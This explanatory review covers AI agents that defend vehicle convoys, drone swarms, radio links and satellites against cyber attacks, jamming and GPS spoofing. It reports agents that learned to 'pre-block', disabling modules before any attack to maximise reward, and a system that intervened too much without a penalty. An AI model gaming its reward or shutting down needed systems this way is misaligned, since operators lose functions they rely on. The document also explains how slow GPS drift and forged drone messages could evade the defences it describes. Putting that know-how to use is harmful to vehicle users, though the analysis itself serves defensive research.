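Two agents worked together, one to isolate modules and one to reset navigation. When the attack came from the media system or from GPS1, the second of two satellite-navigation modules, they brought the vehicle to its destination on time with its cargo. When it came from the first module, GPS0, the isolating agent instead disconnected the distance sensor, which the vehicle needs in a convoy. The false messages continued, and the reward was zero.

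The program that launched the attack also updated a hard-coded detector, after a delay that the researchers varied, so the agents didn't have to detect the attack themselves. In real use, the detector would sometimes miss attacks, attribute them to the wrong module or raise false alarms, and Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that these errors could change the results considerably.

The system makes ten decisions a second, and the researchers hope to keep that rate on an ordinary processor in a real vehicle. That is probably fast enough to respond to a navigation attack that builds up over time, but not to a false brake command that takes effect within a tenth of a second.

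### Pre-blocking: shutting parts down before any attack

All the agents learned early on to disable or block modules at the very start of a run, which the researchers called "pre-blocking". The attack then could not work, so the other agents had nothing to practise on and learned to do nothing.

This was possible because the reward counted vehicles and cargo but not working parts. A truck that arrived on time with its cargo earned 5 whether or not its media system was on. Suppose an attack occurs with probability p, a waiting agent fails to stop it with probability m, and each failure loses L points. Waiting earns 5 − pmL on average. If pre-blocking always works and doesn't delay the truck, it earns the full 5, so waiting can never do better.

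Cheah and colleagues planned to add a reward for keeping systems available. If an agent is penalized for shutting a part down, pre-blocking is worthwhile only when the penalty is less than the probability of an attack times the failure rate times the points at stake. The right penalty therefore depends on how often attacks happen. With an attack in every training run, a 10% failure rate and 5 points at stake, an agent would pre-block for any penalty below 0.5. If attacks occurred on one real mission in a thousand, pre-blocking would be worthwhile only for penalties below 0.0005. An agent trained on constant attacks will therefore shut parts down far too often in service, unless its designers correct for this.

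Pre-blocking is sometimes reasonable, and the researchers didn't want to rule it out completely. Security engineers routinely turn off services that nobody needs, but they can ask the crew first. The agents' only information was that the simulated convoy still arrived.

The researchers tried to discourage the habit by giving the agents more varied training data and letting them observe which modules were already isolated, but it seems to have survived. In the published list of the final agents' choices, the isolating agent disconnects the media system when the detector reports nothing, and the other agent resets navigation whatever it observes. This would explain the success against attacks from the media system, which the agents had already disconnected. It may also explain why agents that could only block messages or cut power earned the full reward every time, although they couldn't reset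 navigation. If they blocked the source early enough, navigation wouldn't have needed a reset.

The results show that the two steps can recover a convoy in simulation, but they are weaker evidence that the agents learned when to take those steps.

A better test would also measure how an agent affects a mission when nobody attacks. The British programme later did this on a military communications network, according to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*. Evaluators compared mission success with and without the agent, which should reveal any harm from pre-blocking.

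The programme also moved closer to real platforms. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports that Cambridge Consultants extended the convoy simulation to attacks on the link between vehicles. Another team put a "cyber first aid" agent on a government drone system, and initial field trials showed that it could be integrated to carry out responses, though the newsletter gives no success rates. According to Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025), the next contract covers cyber situational awareness for human users, or for people working with AI, which is a more cautious goal than a vehicle that defends itself.

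### CyberLLM: language models with a guard

CyberLLM, from the Technical University of Munich, uses language models to find weaknesses in a vehicle's software and choose what to do about them. Scanners examine source code, logs and the connections between components. A decision agent reads their findings and picks one of four levels of response: none, soft, moderate or hard. Another agent turns the chosen level into a plan, starting from a fixed playbook. The language model may add steps that gather evidence or confirm a fix, but its instructions forbid destructive steps.

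Before each step, a guard made of ordinary program rules checks four things:

- The objective must be on an approved list.
- The type of action must suit the objective.
- Every input behind the action must come from an authenticated source.
- The action may write data only to trusted destinations.

A separate language model then assesses whether the action serves the objective. It can block actions that the rules allow, but it can't override the rules' prohibitions.

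These checks might stop an agent from carrying out an intruder's orders, but they do less to stop a legitimate action at the wrong moment, because none of the four rules depends on the vehicle's speed or what the driver is doing. An authorised command to restart a compromised steering computer could pass all four while the vehicle is travelling on a motorway.

The rule for changing the level of response is also worrying on a moving vehicle. Past incidents can raise the level but never lower it, and after the guard refuses a plan or a plan fails, the next attempt must be at least one level stronger. Escalating is the wrong response for the vehicle if the guard refused the plan for being too drastic, though it makes sense against a stubborn intruder in an office. If the decision agent's answer is garbled, the level falls to "none", which is safe only if the response can be delayed.

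Petrovic and colleagues tested how well their system finds flaws in source code, but not how it chooses a response while the vehicle is moving. They wrote nine programs resembling vehicle software, with 47 deliberate flaws in total, and two clean programs. Fixed rules alone found 16 of the flaws. With the language model GPT-4o, the system found 33 and missed 14, mostly subtle errors in logic and timing. It raised no false alarms on the clean programs.

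That is a useful improvement, and newer models would probably find more. But two clean programs are too few to show that false alarms are rare, and the researchers didn't count unexpected findings in the nine flawed programs as errors. Any finding within three lines of a flaw counted as a success, even if it named the wrong type of flaw. More importantly, engineers can find flaws in source code before the vehicle is driven. The researchers plan to try the system in a driving simulator, where its choice of response would begin to matter.

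### Adjusting the controls instead of shutting parts down

Other recent work treats the response as part of driving. The simplest example is *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), in which an alert overrides the cruise control and applies the brakes. This should keep the car from hitting the one in front, but every false alarm would also make it brake, and a vehicle close behind could then hit it.

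RAIL, a system from Wasif, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles*, responds more gradually. It watches for three signs of trouble: the car isn't following its planned curve, a collision is close, or the readings from its lidar (a laser distance sensor) look abnormal. Each sign gets a risk rᵢ between 0 and 1 and a weight wᵢ, and RAIL combines them as

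R = 1 − (1 − w₁r₁)(1 − w₂r₂)(1 − w₃r₃).

The weights are 0.3 for the curve risk, 0.4 for the collision risk and 0.3 for the lidar risk, and RAIL intervenes when R exceeds 0.3. If the curve risk is 0.8 and the others are zero, R is 0.24 and RAIL does not intervene. If the collision risk then rises to 0.5, R becomes 0.44 and RAIL intervenes. A steering error alone can raise R to 0.3 at most, which does not exceed the threshold, so a steering attack on an empty road might not trigger a response until the car is near something.

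When RAIL does intervene, it picks a correction such as limiting the steering, adding some braking or capping the speed. It then blends this with what the piloting agent wanted to do:

u = (1 − α)a + αã,

where a is the piloting agent's action, ã is the corrected action and α is how much control the correction gets. Suppose the piloting agent wants no braking, the correction is 40% braking and α is 0.5. The car then brakes at 20%. No part has to shut down, and a person can still take over.

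In simulation, the researchers interfered with the steering and acceleration commands for five seconds at a time. The car crashed or left the road in 34% of these runs, compared with 65% for the strongest earlier method. When they made the lidar report a phantom obstacle, the figures were 11% and 20%. These are clear improvements, but the car still isn't well defended against attacks on its controls, and a person had to take over in 37% of those attacks.

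RAIL also provides some evidence about the problem behind pre-blocking. Its training includes a small penalty for overriding the piloting agent. When the researchers removed the penalty, the system intervened too much. In tests without attacks, its average speed fell from 22.8 to 16.6 km/h and the share of successful trips fell from 85% to 74%, while safety violations barely changed. The penalty therefore made the system more useful with almost no loss of safety, which is what Co-Decyber's planned availability reward was meant to achieve.

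A learned policy can also choose the response on its own. *Secure Control of Connected and Autonomous Electrified Vehicles Under Adversarial Cyber-Attacks* (2025) describes an agent that defends the second vehicle in a simulated convoy. The agent trained on many combinations of attacks and then had to respond without being told which combination it faced.

Aircraft have fewer safe places to stop. *Robust and Efficient AI-Based Attack Recovery in Autonomous Drones* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) builds on a drone design that switches to a separate recovery controller when it detects an attack, much as a trusted monitor takes over from a complex controller in runtime assurance. Existing versions need a list of safe destinations before take-off, but a roof that was empty then may be crowded when the drone needs to land. The paper proposes that a language model use camera images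 to suggest where to land, while a verifier checks that the place is safe and that the drone can reach it. The researchers haven't yet evaluated the language model or built the verifier. They also want to shrink the model to under 0.2 billion parameters so that it can run quickly on the drone.

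## How can agents keep a communications network working under attack?

Unlike a single vehicle, a communications network can lose a device and still deliver messages by another route. But each agent sees only its own surroundings, and the agents have to coordinate over the same links that the attacker is trying to disrupt. The attacker may have malware running on devices inside the network or jam the radio signal from outside.

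### Eighteen drones with hidden malware

The CAGE Challenges are public contests in which researchers submit blue agents (defenders) to protect simulated networks against red agents (attackers). In each of the first two, one blue agent guarded a small office network, as Kiely, Bowman and colleagues explain in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023). In the third, a team of agents defended a network of drones.

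*Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023) describes a scenario in which 18 drones relay messages for people on the ground after a disaster. Somebody planted malware in every drone during manufacture, and there is no time to remove it or find other drones. The drones keep moving within a square 100 units wide, and each can reach others within 30 units.

At every step, each drone sends a message to another drone chosen at random. An episode lasts up to 500 steps, or 9,000 messages. The team starts at zero and loses a point for each message that red agents block or intercept, that has no route, or that the network drops for lack of bandwidth. If red agents take over every drone, all remaining messages count as lost. A score of −900 means about one message in ten failed.

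At each step, the malware has a 5% chance of activating on some drone. It immediately replaces the blue agent with a red one that has full control. The red agent may flood another drone with traffic, block a neighbour, silently intercept messages or try to break into a neighbour. Half of all break-in attempts fail, and a successful one gives only limited access at first. The blue agent on that drone then has one step to remove the intruder before it takes over.

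A blue agent can try to remove an intruder with limited access from its own drone, which works 90% of the time. It can also try to retake a drone that a red agent fully controls. This works 75% of the time and uses 10 of the 100 units of bandwidth that each drone along the route has per step. The blue agent can also block or unblock traffic from a particular drone, and it can broadcast a 16-bit message to its neighbours at every step.

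### How silence gives a captured drone away

Hicks and colleagues named their method after the canaries that miners took underground to warn them of gas. At every step, each blue agent broadcasts its drone's identity number as a canary. When malware takes over a drone, its blue agent disappears and the broadcasts stop. Neighbours detect this at the next step. They usually block traffic from the drone, try to retake it, and then lift the block, but sometimes they try to retake it immediately without blocking it.

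The neighbours also broadcast a warning, or whistle, that identifies the captured drone. Drones that hear a whistle repeat it, so the warning reaches parts of the swarm that were never in range of the captured drone. Each whistle fits into 16 bits. The sender's identity and the captured drone's identity take five bits each, which is enough to number 18 drones. One more bit marks whether the warning is an original or a repeat, and the other five are unused.

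An agent can also stop hearing from a drone because that drone has flown out of range. The agent therefore clears its list of neighbours and starts listening again whenever its own drone moves. When it has no other drone to repair, it removes any intruder from its own drone as a precaution. These removals make up just over 80% of its actions.

The method doesn't require anyone to recognise the malware. Silent interception never triggers the drones' detection tool, so a missing canary may be the only sign of it.

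### Why the hand-written method beat learning

The scores below are averages over 1,000 simulated episodes. The learned agents used reinforcement learning.

| Defence | Average score | Messages lost, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | −8,292 | 92% |
| Learned agents | −7,618 | 85% |
| Learned agents that exchange messages | −6,745 | 75% |
| Hand-written canary method | −1,578 | 18% |
| Hand-written and learned agents mixed | −1,488 | 17% |
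| No malware at all | −355 | 4% |

The last row isn't zero because some messages are addressed to drones that no route can reach. Plain learning did only a little better than no defence, and worse than a one-line rule (always removing intruders from your own drone), which scored −7,397.

Lack of memory was one reason. An agent can notice a missing canary only if it knows that it received one at the previous step. The contest's standard observations describe only the present, so the learned policy could not have discovered the canary method however long it trained. When Hicks and colleagues added a record of recent actions and an estimate of which neighbours needed repair, the score rose to −6,884, but most of the gap remained.

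Learning as a team is also much harder than learning alone. Each agent must learn to respond to neighbours whose behaviour is changing too. When the score improves, it is hard to tell which of the 18 agents caused it. Messages make learning harder still, because an agent that could send any 16-bit message would have more than 65,000 possible messages to explore. The researchers didn't try the standard remedy, in which a central program that sees the whole network guides the agents only during training.

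They also blamed the reward, because it penalized agents for messages that no agent could have saved. Their figures don't support this very well. Agents trained without those penalties scored slightly worse on average, at −6,884 compared with −6,771, though their scores varied less.

The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because people who understood the contest wrote the canary method specifically for it, while the learned agents had to discover everything by trial and error. The learned agents did much better when they worked with hand-written expert agents. Hicks and colleagues first put one learner among 17 hand-written agents, then gradually increased the number of learners to 14, beyond which performance fell. The best mixture had seven hand-written agents and 11 learned ones.

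That mixture beat the purely hand-written team by 90 points, or about one message in a hundred. Its learned agents also relied on the canary protocol, because background software read the canaries and whistles and showed them which neighbours needed repair. Learning seems to have slightly improved the choice of action, after people had solved the harder problem of detecting which neighbours were compromised.

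Learned agents sometimes do better than hand-written ones. In the second CAGE Challenge, Kiely and colleagues found that the most capable entries used a learned program to choose between several trained defenders. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a virtual computer network with simulated users and an automated attacker. Their learned agents defended it more efficiently overall than a hand-written policy and came closest to human operators. Such comparisons depend heavily on the quality of the hand-written rules, and the canary method was unusually good. The fourth CAGE Challenge is harder again for defenders because each of its five blue agents sees only its own segment of a larger network, according to *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks*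 (2025).

### What an attacker could do with forged canaries

The canary method works because the simulated malware never sends a canary. Real malware with full control of a drone could keep broadcasting that drone's identity number, and its neighbours would notice nothing. Flooding and break-ins would still set off the drones' detection tools some of the time, but the published method responds to missing canaries and whistles, not to those alerts. A captured drone could therefore read messages for the rest of the mission.

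A captured drone could do more damage by forging whistles that identify a healthy drone as compromised. Other drones would then repeat the false report, block the healthy drone's traffic and try to retake it. Ten attempts to retake drones through the same relay in one step would use up all the relay's bandwidth, so the attacker could use the defence to shut down the network. A jammer could achieve part of the same effect without malware by drowning out a healthy drone's canaries.

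Digital signatures would stop a captured drone from posing as another one, but malware that controls a drone can probably sign messages with that drone's own key. The 16-bit limit also leaves only five spare bits for a signature code, so an attacker would guess a valid one about once in every 32 tries. Waiting for whistles from two separate drones would protect against one drone sending false whistles, but not two, and it would slow the response.

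Hicks and colleagues expect attackers to turn such protocols against their users, and suggest training agents against opponents that try to do this. *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications* (2025) also warns that designers have to account for eavesdropping and spoofing, which makes the protocol more complicated.

Agents can also invent their own messages. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Contractor, Li and Al Mallah, 2025) describes simulated defenders that learned to do this while learning to respond to attacks. During training, the receiver's errors feed back through the message to the sender, which learns to send what the receiver needs. The agents also learn to limit their communication. An invented code might be harder for an attacker to forge at first, but it would also be harder for engineers to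 check, and malware on a captured drone could copy the agent that uses the code.

### What an agent can change when someone jams the radio

Jamming doesn't require access to any device. A receiver can decode a signal only if the signal is strong enough compared with everything else it picks up. Engineers measure this as

γ = S / (N + J),

where S is the power of the wanted signal, N is the background noise and J is the power of the jamming. Grekhov, Kharchenko and Kondratiuk (2026), in *Deep Q-Network Based Resilient Drone Communication*, simulate a drone with S = 1 and N = 0.05, before allowing for fading. On a clear channel, γ is 20. A jammer with a power of 0.5 cuts it to 1.8, and one with a power of 1.2 cuts it to 0.8.

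The agent first has to find out where the jamming is. *Fast Adaptive Anti-Jamming Channel Access via Deep Q Learning* (Zhang, Wu and Hu, 2025) simulates a receiver that divides its band into 200 narrow slices and measures the power in each one every millisecond. The last 200 sets of measurements form a 200-by-200 picture, with frequency along one side and time along the other. A jammer sweeping across the band appears as a diagonal line. An image-processing neural network uses the picture to estimate how well each channel will work next.

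The agent can then respond in several ways:

- **Channel.** Moving to a clear channel removes J completely until the jammer follows.
- **Power.** Doubling the transmitter's power doubles γ. It also uses more of the battery and makes the transmitter easier to find.
- **Coding.** The transmitter can send fewer bits at a time, in a form that the receiver can decode at a lower γ. The link becomes slower but more reliable.
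- **Antenna direction.** A receiver with several antennas can combine their signals so that the jammer's contributions cancel out, which reduces J.
- **Route.** The network can send the message through devices that the jammer doesn't reach.

*How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learned to adjust transmission power, coding and channel together without knowing the jammer's strategy in advance. The jammer listens for transmissions and attacks the ones it detects, so raising the power helps a signal survive interference but also makes an attack more likely.

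A satellite can't easily avoid a nearby jammer by changing its antenna's direction. If a user and a jammer are a kilometre apart on the ground, their directions from a satellite 500 kilometres overhead differ by only about a tenth of a degree. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (2026) explains that even a very large antenna array on one satellite struggles to separate them. It proposes linking several satellites by laser so that they work as one enormous antenna, which could cancel the jammer's signal more easily. The links would have to be fast and keep working during the attack.

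Satellite networks can also reroute traffic. In *Queue-Aware and Resilient Routing in LEO Satellite Networks Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), trained agents route data through a simulated layer of Starlink satellites, accounting for congestion and position. Jamming may knock out several satellites or links at once, and traffic diverted around the gap can overload neighboring satellites.

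### The channel game

Researchers have studied channel hopping more than any other response, and a simple game shows when learning helps. Suppose that at each hop, the transmitter picks one of ten channels and the jammer blocks one, without either seeing the other's choice. If the transmitter picks at random, the jammer blocks the right channel one time in ten whatever its strategy, so 90% of the messages get through.

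Now suppose the transmitter has learned a pattern, such as going through channels 1 to 10 in order. The jammer only has to work out the pattern, and then it can block every message. In general, if the transmitter uses channel i with probability pᵢ and the jammer knows these probabilities, the jammer blocks the most likely channel. The share of messages that gets through is

1 − max pᵢ.

If an agent picks one channel 40% of the time, a jammer that always blocks that channel will stop 40% of its transmissions. The highest success rate the agent can guarantee is 90%, which requires picking each of the ten channels with probability 1/10. These probabilities must apply to the next hop, given everything the jammer has seen so far. An agent that cycles through channels 1 to 10 in order uses them all equally often, but the jammer can predict its next hop.

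Learning helps when the jammer is predictable. If the jammer always blocks channel 3 out of ten, an agent that learns to avoid that channel gets everything through, compared with 90% for an agent that hops randomly over all ten. Learning can therefore gain at most ten percentage points over random hopping, but an agent can lose ninety if the jammer learns its pattern. A sensible compromise is to learn which channels to avoid and choose randomly among the rest. An agent that hops randomly over the other nine channels gets 100% through while the jammer stays on channel 3. If the jammer starts attacking those nine, the agent still gets 8/9, or 89%, through, which is one point less than it would get by hopping over all ten.

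The game assumes that the jammer has to guess the channel, but some jammers listen for the signal and follow it. Against these, hopping quickly matters more than hopping randomly. *Ultra-CAN* (2026), a design for drone radios, divides each stay on a channel into bursts of 10 microseconds. If the transmitter stays for D bursts and the jammer needs R bursts to react, the jammer can hit roughly (D − R)/D of them. A jammer that needs four bursts to react can therefore hit 75% of a 16-burst stay and none of a four-burst stay. A jammer that sweeps blindly over the design's eight channels should hit one hop in eight (12.5%), and the measured figure was 12.2%. Hopping doesn't help against a jammer strong enough to cover the whole band, so the agent has to rely on power, coding, antennas or another route.

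### Learned hopping in practice

The drone simulation by Grekhov and colleagues is similar to the channel game. It has 16 channels and a jammer that counts the drone's past moves, then blocks the channel the drone has most often switched to from its current one. The agent loses a lot of reward when the jammer hits it and gets a small bonus for using its channels evenly. The agent got 96.3% of transmissions past the stronger of two jammers and 97.3% past the weaker one. Random hopping would get 15/16, or 93.8%, past either.

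The researchers take this as evidence that the agent learned to be unpredictable, which seems doubtful because they measured only how evenly it used the channels. An agent that cycled through the channels in a fixed order would score perfectly on that measure. By the end of training, the agent chose its highest-valued channel about 95% of the time. It probably beat the jammer by changing its habits faster than the jammer's counts could reflect. A jammer with a better model of the agent might do much more damage. The researchers also describe truly random hopping as vulnerable to a jammer that learns, but past hops in a truly random sequence give no information about the next one.

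Zhang and colleagues tested both sides of the game with ten channels. Against jamming that followed a fixed pattern, ordinary hopping got about 65% of the traffic through, a standard learned agent got 97% through, and their improved agent got nearly 100% through. The gain is larger than in the small game because the simulated jamming hits more than one channel per hop.

They then added a second jammer, which could learn and could block three neighbouring channels at once. With this jammer's policy frozen, the improved agent got about 95% through. When the jammer updated as often as the agent, the figure fell to about 70%. The agent's advantage therefore lasts only while it learns faster than the jammer, and operators in the field can't be sure how fast an enemy's jammer learns.

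In the simulation, the receiver picks the channel and tells the transmitter over a separate control link, which the jammer can listen to but never jams. On a real battlefield, the enemy would have good reason to jam that link first.

Hardware tests of learned anti-jamming are much smaller. Grekhov and colleagues describe an earlier prototype called JaX, which has two antennas and a neural network that detects how many jammers are present and the phases of their signals. A second program then cancels the interference. Its developers tested it on software-defined radios, whose behaviour engineers can change in code, and found that it coped with various types of jammer. *Cooperative Mitigation against Learning-Based Reactive Jammers* (2026) used three such radios to check whether a jammer with trained classifiers could detect that its victims had started using countermeasures. These are bench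 tests, so they provide little evidence of how well these methods would work on a moving drone several kilometres from its operator.

### Agents in mobile networks

Mobile networks provide better hardware evidence, although the agents are much simpler. A 5G base station normally uses each phone's report of channel quality to choose its coding and how many bits to send at a time. A jammer that rapidly switches on and off defeats this because the channel has changed by the time the base station acts on a report. The base station then sends too fast, the phone can't decode the data, and the base station has to send it again.

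In *An Open-RAN Testbed for Detecting and Mitigating Radio-Access Anomalies*, Bogucka, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025) built an agent that responds to jamming. It runs on Open RAN, a type of mobile network that lets outside software read a base station's measurements and change its settings. The agent calculates the share of recent data blocks that a phone failed to decode. If the share exceeds a threshold, the agent assumes that someone is jamming the signal and makes the base station use very robust coding. The agent's rules are fixed rather than learned, although engineers calibrate the settings for each station.

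The researchers tested it indoors with a real phone and a real jammer. They measured how long it took for 95% of packets to make the round trip:

| Jamming | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 40 ms | – |
| Constant | 80 ms | 52.6 ms |
| On and off every 100 ms | 199 ms | 56.3 ms |

The agent removed nearly all the extra harm from on-off jamming. It was less successful at detecting jamming. Even when it looked at the last 10,000 blocks, the researchers report only that it had a better than even chance of detecting either type. Weak jamming was the hardest to detect, but it did almost no harm.

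The agent changes only the coding because more power would interfere with neighbouring cells, and a new frequency would require many cells, possibly from several operators, to switch together. A drone swarm with its own band has more freedom.

*Jamming Detection in 5G/6G Networks* (Hoffmann, Kulacz and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer test, on laboratory equipment that imitates a base station and the radio channel. With the agent, the share of data blocks that needed resending fell from 37.8% to 6.0%, and the average number of extra attempts per block fell 86%, from 0.61 to 0.084, based on about 416,000 blocks with the agent and the same number without it. Without the agent, the base station kept sending at nearly its fastest setting through most of the attack.

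The agent also ran in an over-the-air laboratory with commercial devices. It detected simulated jamming that raised the share of failed blocks from almost nothing to about 20%, but it didn't yet change the coding in response. The large improvement therefore comes from laboratory emulation, not from this more realistic test.

The response relies on robust coding, which carries far less data per second, so it suits short steering commands but not live video. After each alarm, the agent keeps the link slow for a set period, so a jammer might be able to keep it slow with occasional short bursts instead of transmitting continuously. The researchers didn't test a jammer that knew about the agent.

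Bogucka's group built a second agent for attacks in which a hacked device floods the network with connection requests rather than noise. The agent uses each signal's travel time to work out how far away the device is, and learns how many requests normally arrive from each distance. When far too many arrive from one distance, it rejects requests from there. This works only for stationary devices, such as some sensors. It could presumably also block innocent devices at the same distance from the mast.

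### Agents on satellites

Satellites seem ideal for cyber-defence agents because operators can't physically reach them and may be in contact for only part of each orbit. So far, though, the cyber-defence systems flown on satellites mainly detect attacks.

The consulting firm Deloitte built an intrusion detection system called Silent Shield and launched it on a small satellite, Deloitte-1. Its staff planned 20 attacks on the satellite and had carried out six when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Satellite Will Help Cyber Defenders Train to Stop Hackers in Orbit* reported on the project. Silent Shield had detected all six. In one, malware impersonated another part of the payload. This is easy to do because Deloitte-1, like most satellites, doesn't check where messages on its internal bus come from.

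Six out of six is encouraging, but Deloitte chose the attacks, started with the simpler ones and gave the attackers access that a real intruder would have to gain. It planned to let outside organisations attack the satellite next, which would be a fairer test.

Silent Shield sends alerts to controllers on the ground but can't respond to what it finds, because it receives data through a one-way connection and can't send anything to the satellite's own software. This rules out a harmful response and makes it difficult for an intruder to get into the satellite through the detector. Deloitte launched two more satellites on 29 March 2026 and is developing a software-only version for satellites already in orbit (Deloitte, 2026). That version could protect many more spacecraft, but it would presumably lack the physical one-way connection.

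Students at the University of Alabama in Huntsville adapted another detector, their Small Satellite Defender, to run on a Lockheed Martin satellite. It passed all its in-flight tests while using little power and bandwidth, and it sends reports to the ground.

The newest example from a network in service is a product called Argo. SecurityWeek's *AI-Assisted Tool Helped Secure Satellite Communication System After 2022 Russian Hacking* (2026) reports that it is now being used to prove the resilience of Viasat's satellite network, which Russian hackers attacked in 2022. This kind of work can find weaknesses before an attack, but it doesn't replace an autonomous agent that defends the network during one.

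Deloitte's Ryan Roberts wants later versions of Silent Shield to take actions that operators have approved in advance, such as turning off a payload, reorienting the satellite or putting it into safe mode. Meyers gives some reasons for caution in *AI-Powered On-Orbit Intrusion Detection Becomes a New Line of Defense*. Radiation makes spacecraft readings behave oddly even without an attack, and spacecraft have little power or computing capacity for the AI that might tell the difference. In one academic experiment, the detector filled the spacecraft's drive with logs, and the operators had to shut it down almost immediately. That detector only kept records, but one allowed to put a satellite into safe mode could cut off everyone who relied on the satellite each time it mistook radiation for an intruder.

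## How does AI drive and fly when links or satellite navigation fail?

When a jammer defeats every countermeasure on a radio network, its vehicles must rely on their onboard systems, and the piloting agent must keep them on course.

### From sensors to steering

Many times a second, a piloting agent reads its sensors, estimates its position and surroundings, plans a path, and sends commands to a vehicle's steering and brakes or an aircraft's engine and control surfaces.

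Satellite navigation, of which GPS is the American system, mainly feeds the position estimate. An aircraft that loses it can still stay level, because inertial sensors measure rotation and acceleration without any outside signal. A car can still follow its lane by camera. But the agent gradually loses track of where it is on the map. To get a position from inertial sensors, it adds up acceleration into speed and speed into distance, and the errors add up too. A constant acceleration error b produces, after t seconds, a position error of

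½bt².

An acceleration error of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, puts the position off by 0.7 metres after 12 seconds, 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Short gaps in satellite navigation are therefore easy to bridge, but long ones require another source of position, such as a camera that recognises landmarks.

The effect of losing the operator's link depends on where the planning happens. A robotaxi plans on board, so it can keep driving. A remotely piloted drone relies on a person to watch the video, judge its position and pick its path, so it loses all three functions when a jammer cuts the link.

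### How an agent checks its satellite position

Jamming is easy to notice because the receiver stops reporting a position. Under spoofing, the receiver keeps reporting one, but it is false. Some defences examine the radio signal itself, but *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) points out that these can need special antennas that many autonomous vehicles lack. The alternative is software that compares the satellite position with everything else aboard:

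- Inertial sensors show how the vehicle has accelerated and turned, but their errors grow with time.
- Wheel sensors show how far a car has travelled, though a slipping or worn tyre throws them off.
- Cameras and lidar show movement past nearby objects. They can also match the scene to a stored map, which gives a position whose error doesn't grow.
- A road map rules out positions in rivers and buildings, but not positions further along the same road.

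#### A drift that gets past the check

Suppose a car receives a satellite position once a second. Its agent predicts the car's position from the wheel and inertial sensors, then moves that prediction part of the way towards the satellite position:

new estimate = prediction + K × (satellite position − prediction).

K is the weight given to the satellites, here 0.2. Like the navigation module in the Co-Decyber convoy, the agent ignores any satellite position too far from its own estimate, here more than 3 metres. If a spoofer suddenly shifts the position by 50 metres, the agent rejects it.

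If the spoofer shifts the position forward by only half a metre each second, the first gap is half a metre, so the agent accepts the position and moves its estimate slightly the wrong way. The next prediction starts from that estimate, so it already contains part of the error. The gap grows until the estimate drifts as fast as the false position. At that point 0.2 times the gap equals half a metre, so the gap settles at 2.5 metres. This is under the limit, so the agent keeps accepting the false positions. After a minute the satellite position is 30 metres wrong and the car's estimate is 28 metres wrong.

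The check fails because it compares the signal with an estimate that the signal has already corrupted. A better check records the car's motion without using the satellites. Every second, it compares the distance travelled over the last 30 seconds in this record with the distance measured by satellite, and it raises an alarm if the two differ by more than 10 metres. The table shows how both checks perform on a car travelling at 20 metres a second.

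| Case | Gap in the first check (limit 3 m) | Mismatch over 30 seconds (limit 10 m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden 50 m jump | 50 m | 50 m | Caught at once |
| Drift of 0.5 m/s | 2.5 m | 15 m | Caught after about 20 seconds |
| Drift of 0.3 m/s | 1.5 m | 9 m | Missed |
| No attack, wheel sensor 1% wrong | 1 m | 6 m | No alarm |

The slower drift still goes undetected, and after five minutes it has moved the position by 90 metres. Engineers could catch it by lowering the 30-second limit, but a limit below 6 metres would cause constant false alarms on a car with a slightly inaccurate wheel sensor.

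Drift along a straight road is harder to catch than sideways drift, because the road may look much the same 30 metres further on. A sideways drift of half a metre a second would put the estimated position in the next lane within about seven seconds, while the camera still showed the car in its own lane.

#### How quickly real checks work

Published checks for spoofed satellite signals have been slow. *Carrier-phase and IMU based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Ground Vehicles* (2022) describes an earlier method that took 15 seconds to detect a drift of 5 metres a second, by which time the position would be 75 metres wrong, and another that took three minutes. The paper proposes a test based on the phase of the satellite's radio wave, which reveals much smaller mismatches. A spoofer would presumably have to reproduce small, hard-to-predict movements of the car to pass this test.

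Other researchers train software to recognise how a mismatch develops. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2026) treats each small inconsistency as weak evidence that becomes convincing if it persists. A closely related system, described by Sabir, Pang and Ashraf in *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), detected both attacks in one dataset within four readings of their start. Two attacks are too few to establish how often the system would miss an attack.

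A capable spoofer can also fake a whole journey that follows real roads and fits the car's actual movements. On a grid of city streets, for example, a left turn on one street produces the same inertial sensor readings as a left turn on the next. According to *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation*, such an attack can entirely evade comparisons of position and distance, though the spoofer often has to know the car's location, route and destination. The paper suggests also comparing the manoeuvre implied by the satellite data with the camera images.

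Doctored road signs can also mislead cameras, and bad weather or tall buildings can obstruct them. Medam's proposed agent for connected cars would then pass every message containing a position to a roadside computer, which is cautious but produces more false escalations.

Detecting spoofing doesn't restore the true position. Once the agent stops using satellite signals, it has to navigate with its other sensors, as a jammed vehicle does.

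### AI pilots, from simulated dogfights to uncrewed fighters

In August 2020, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the AlphaDogfight trials, in which agents from eight teams fought each other in simulated F-16 fighters. The winning agent, which the company Heron Systems trained by reinforcement learning, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0. But it relied on head-on gun attacks that Air Force training rules forbid. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position, so the trials tested planning and control but not the ability to work out where everything is.

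DARPA and the Air Force next put agents in the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can fly it. The agents made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during that period. The flights included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots were aboard the X-62A to take over if needed, but they never had to during the dogfights.

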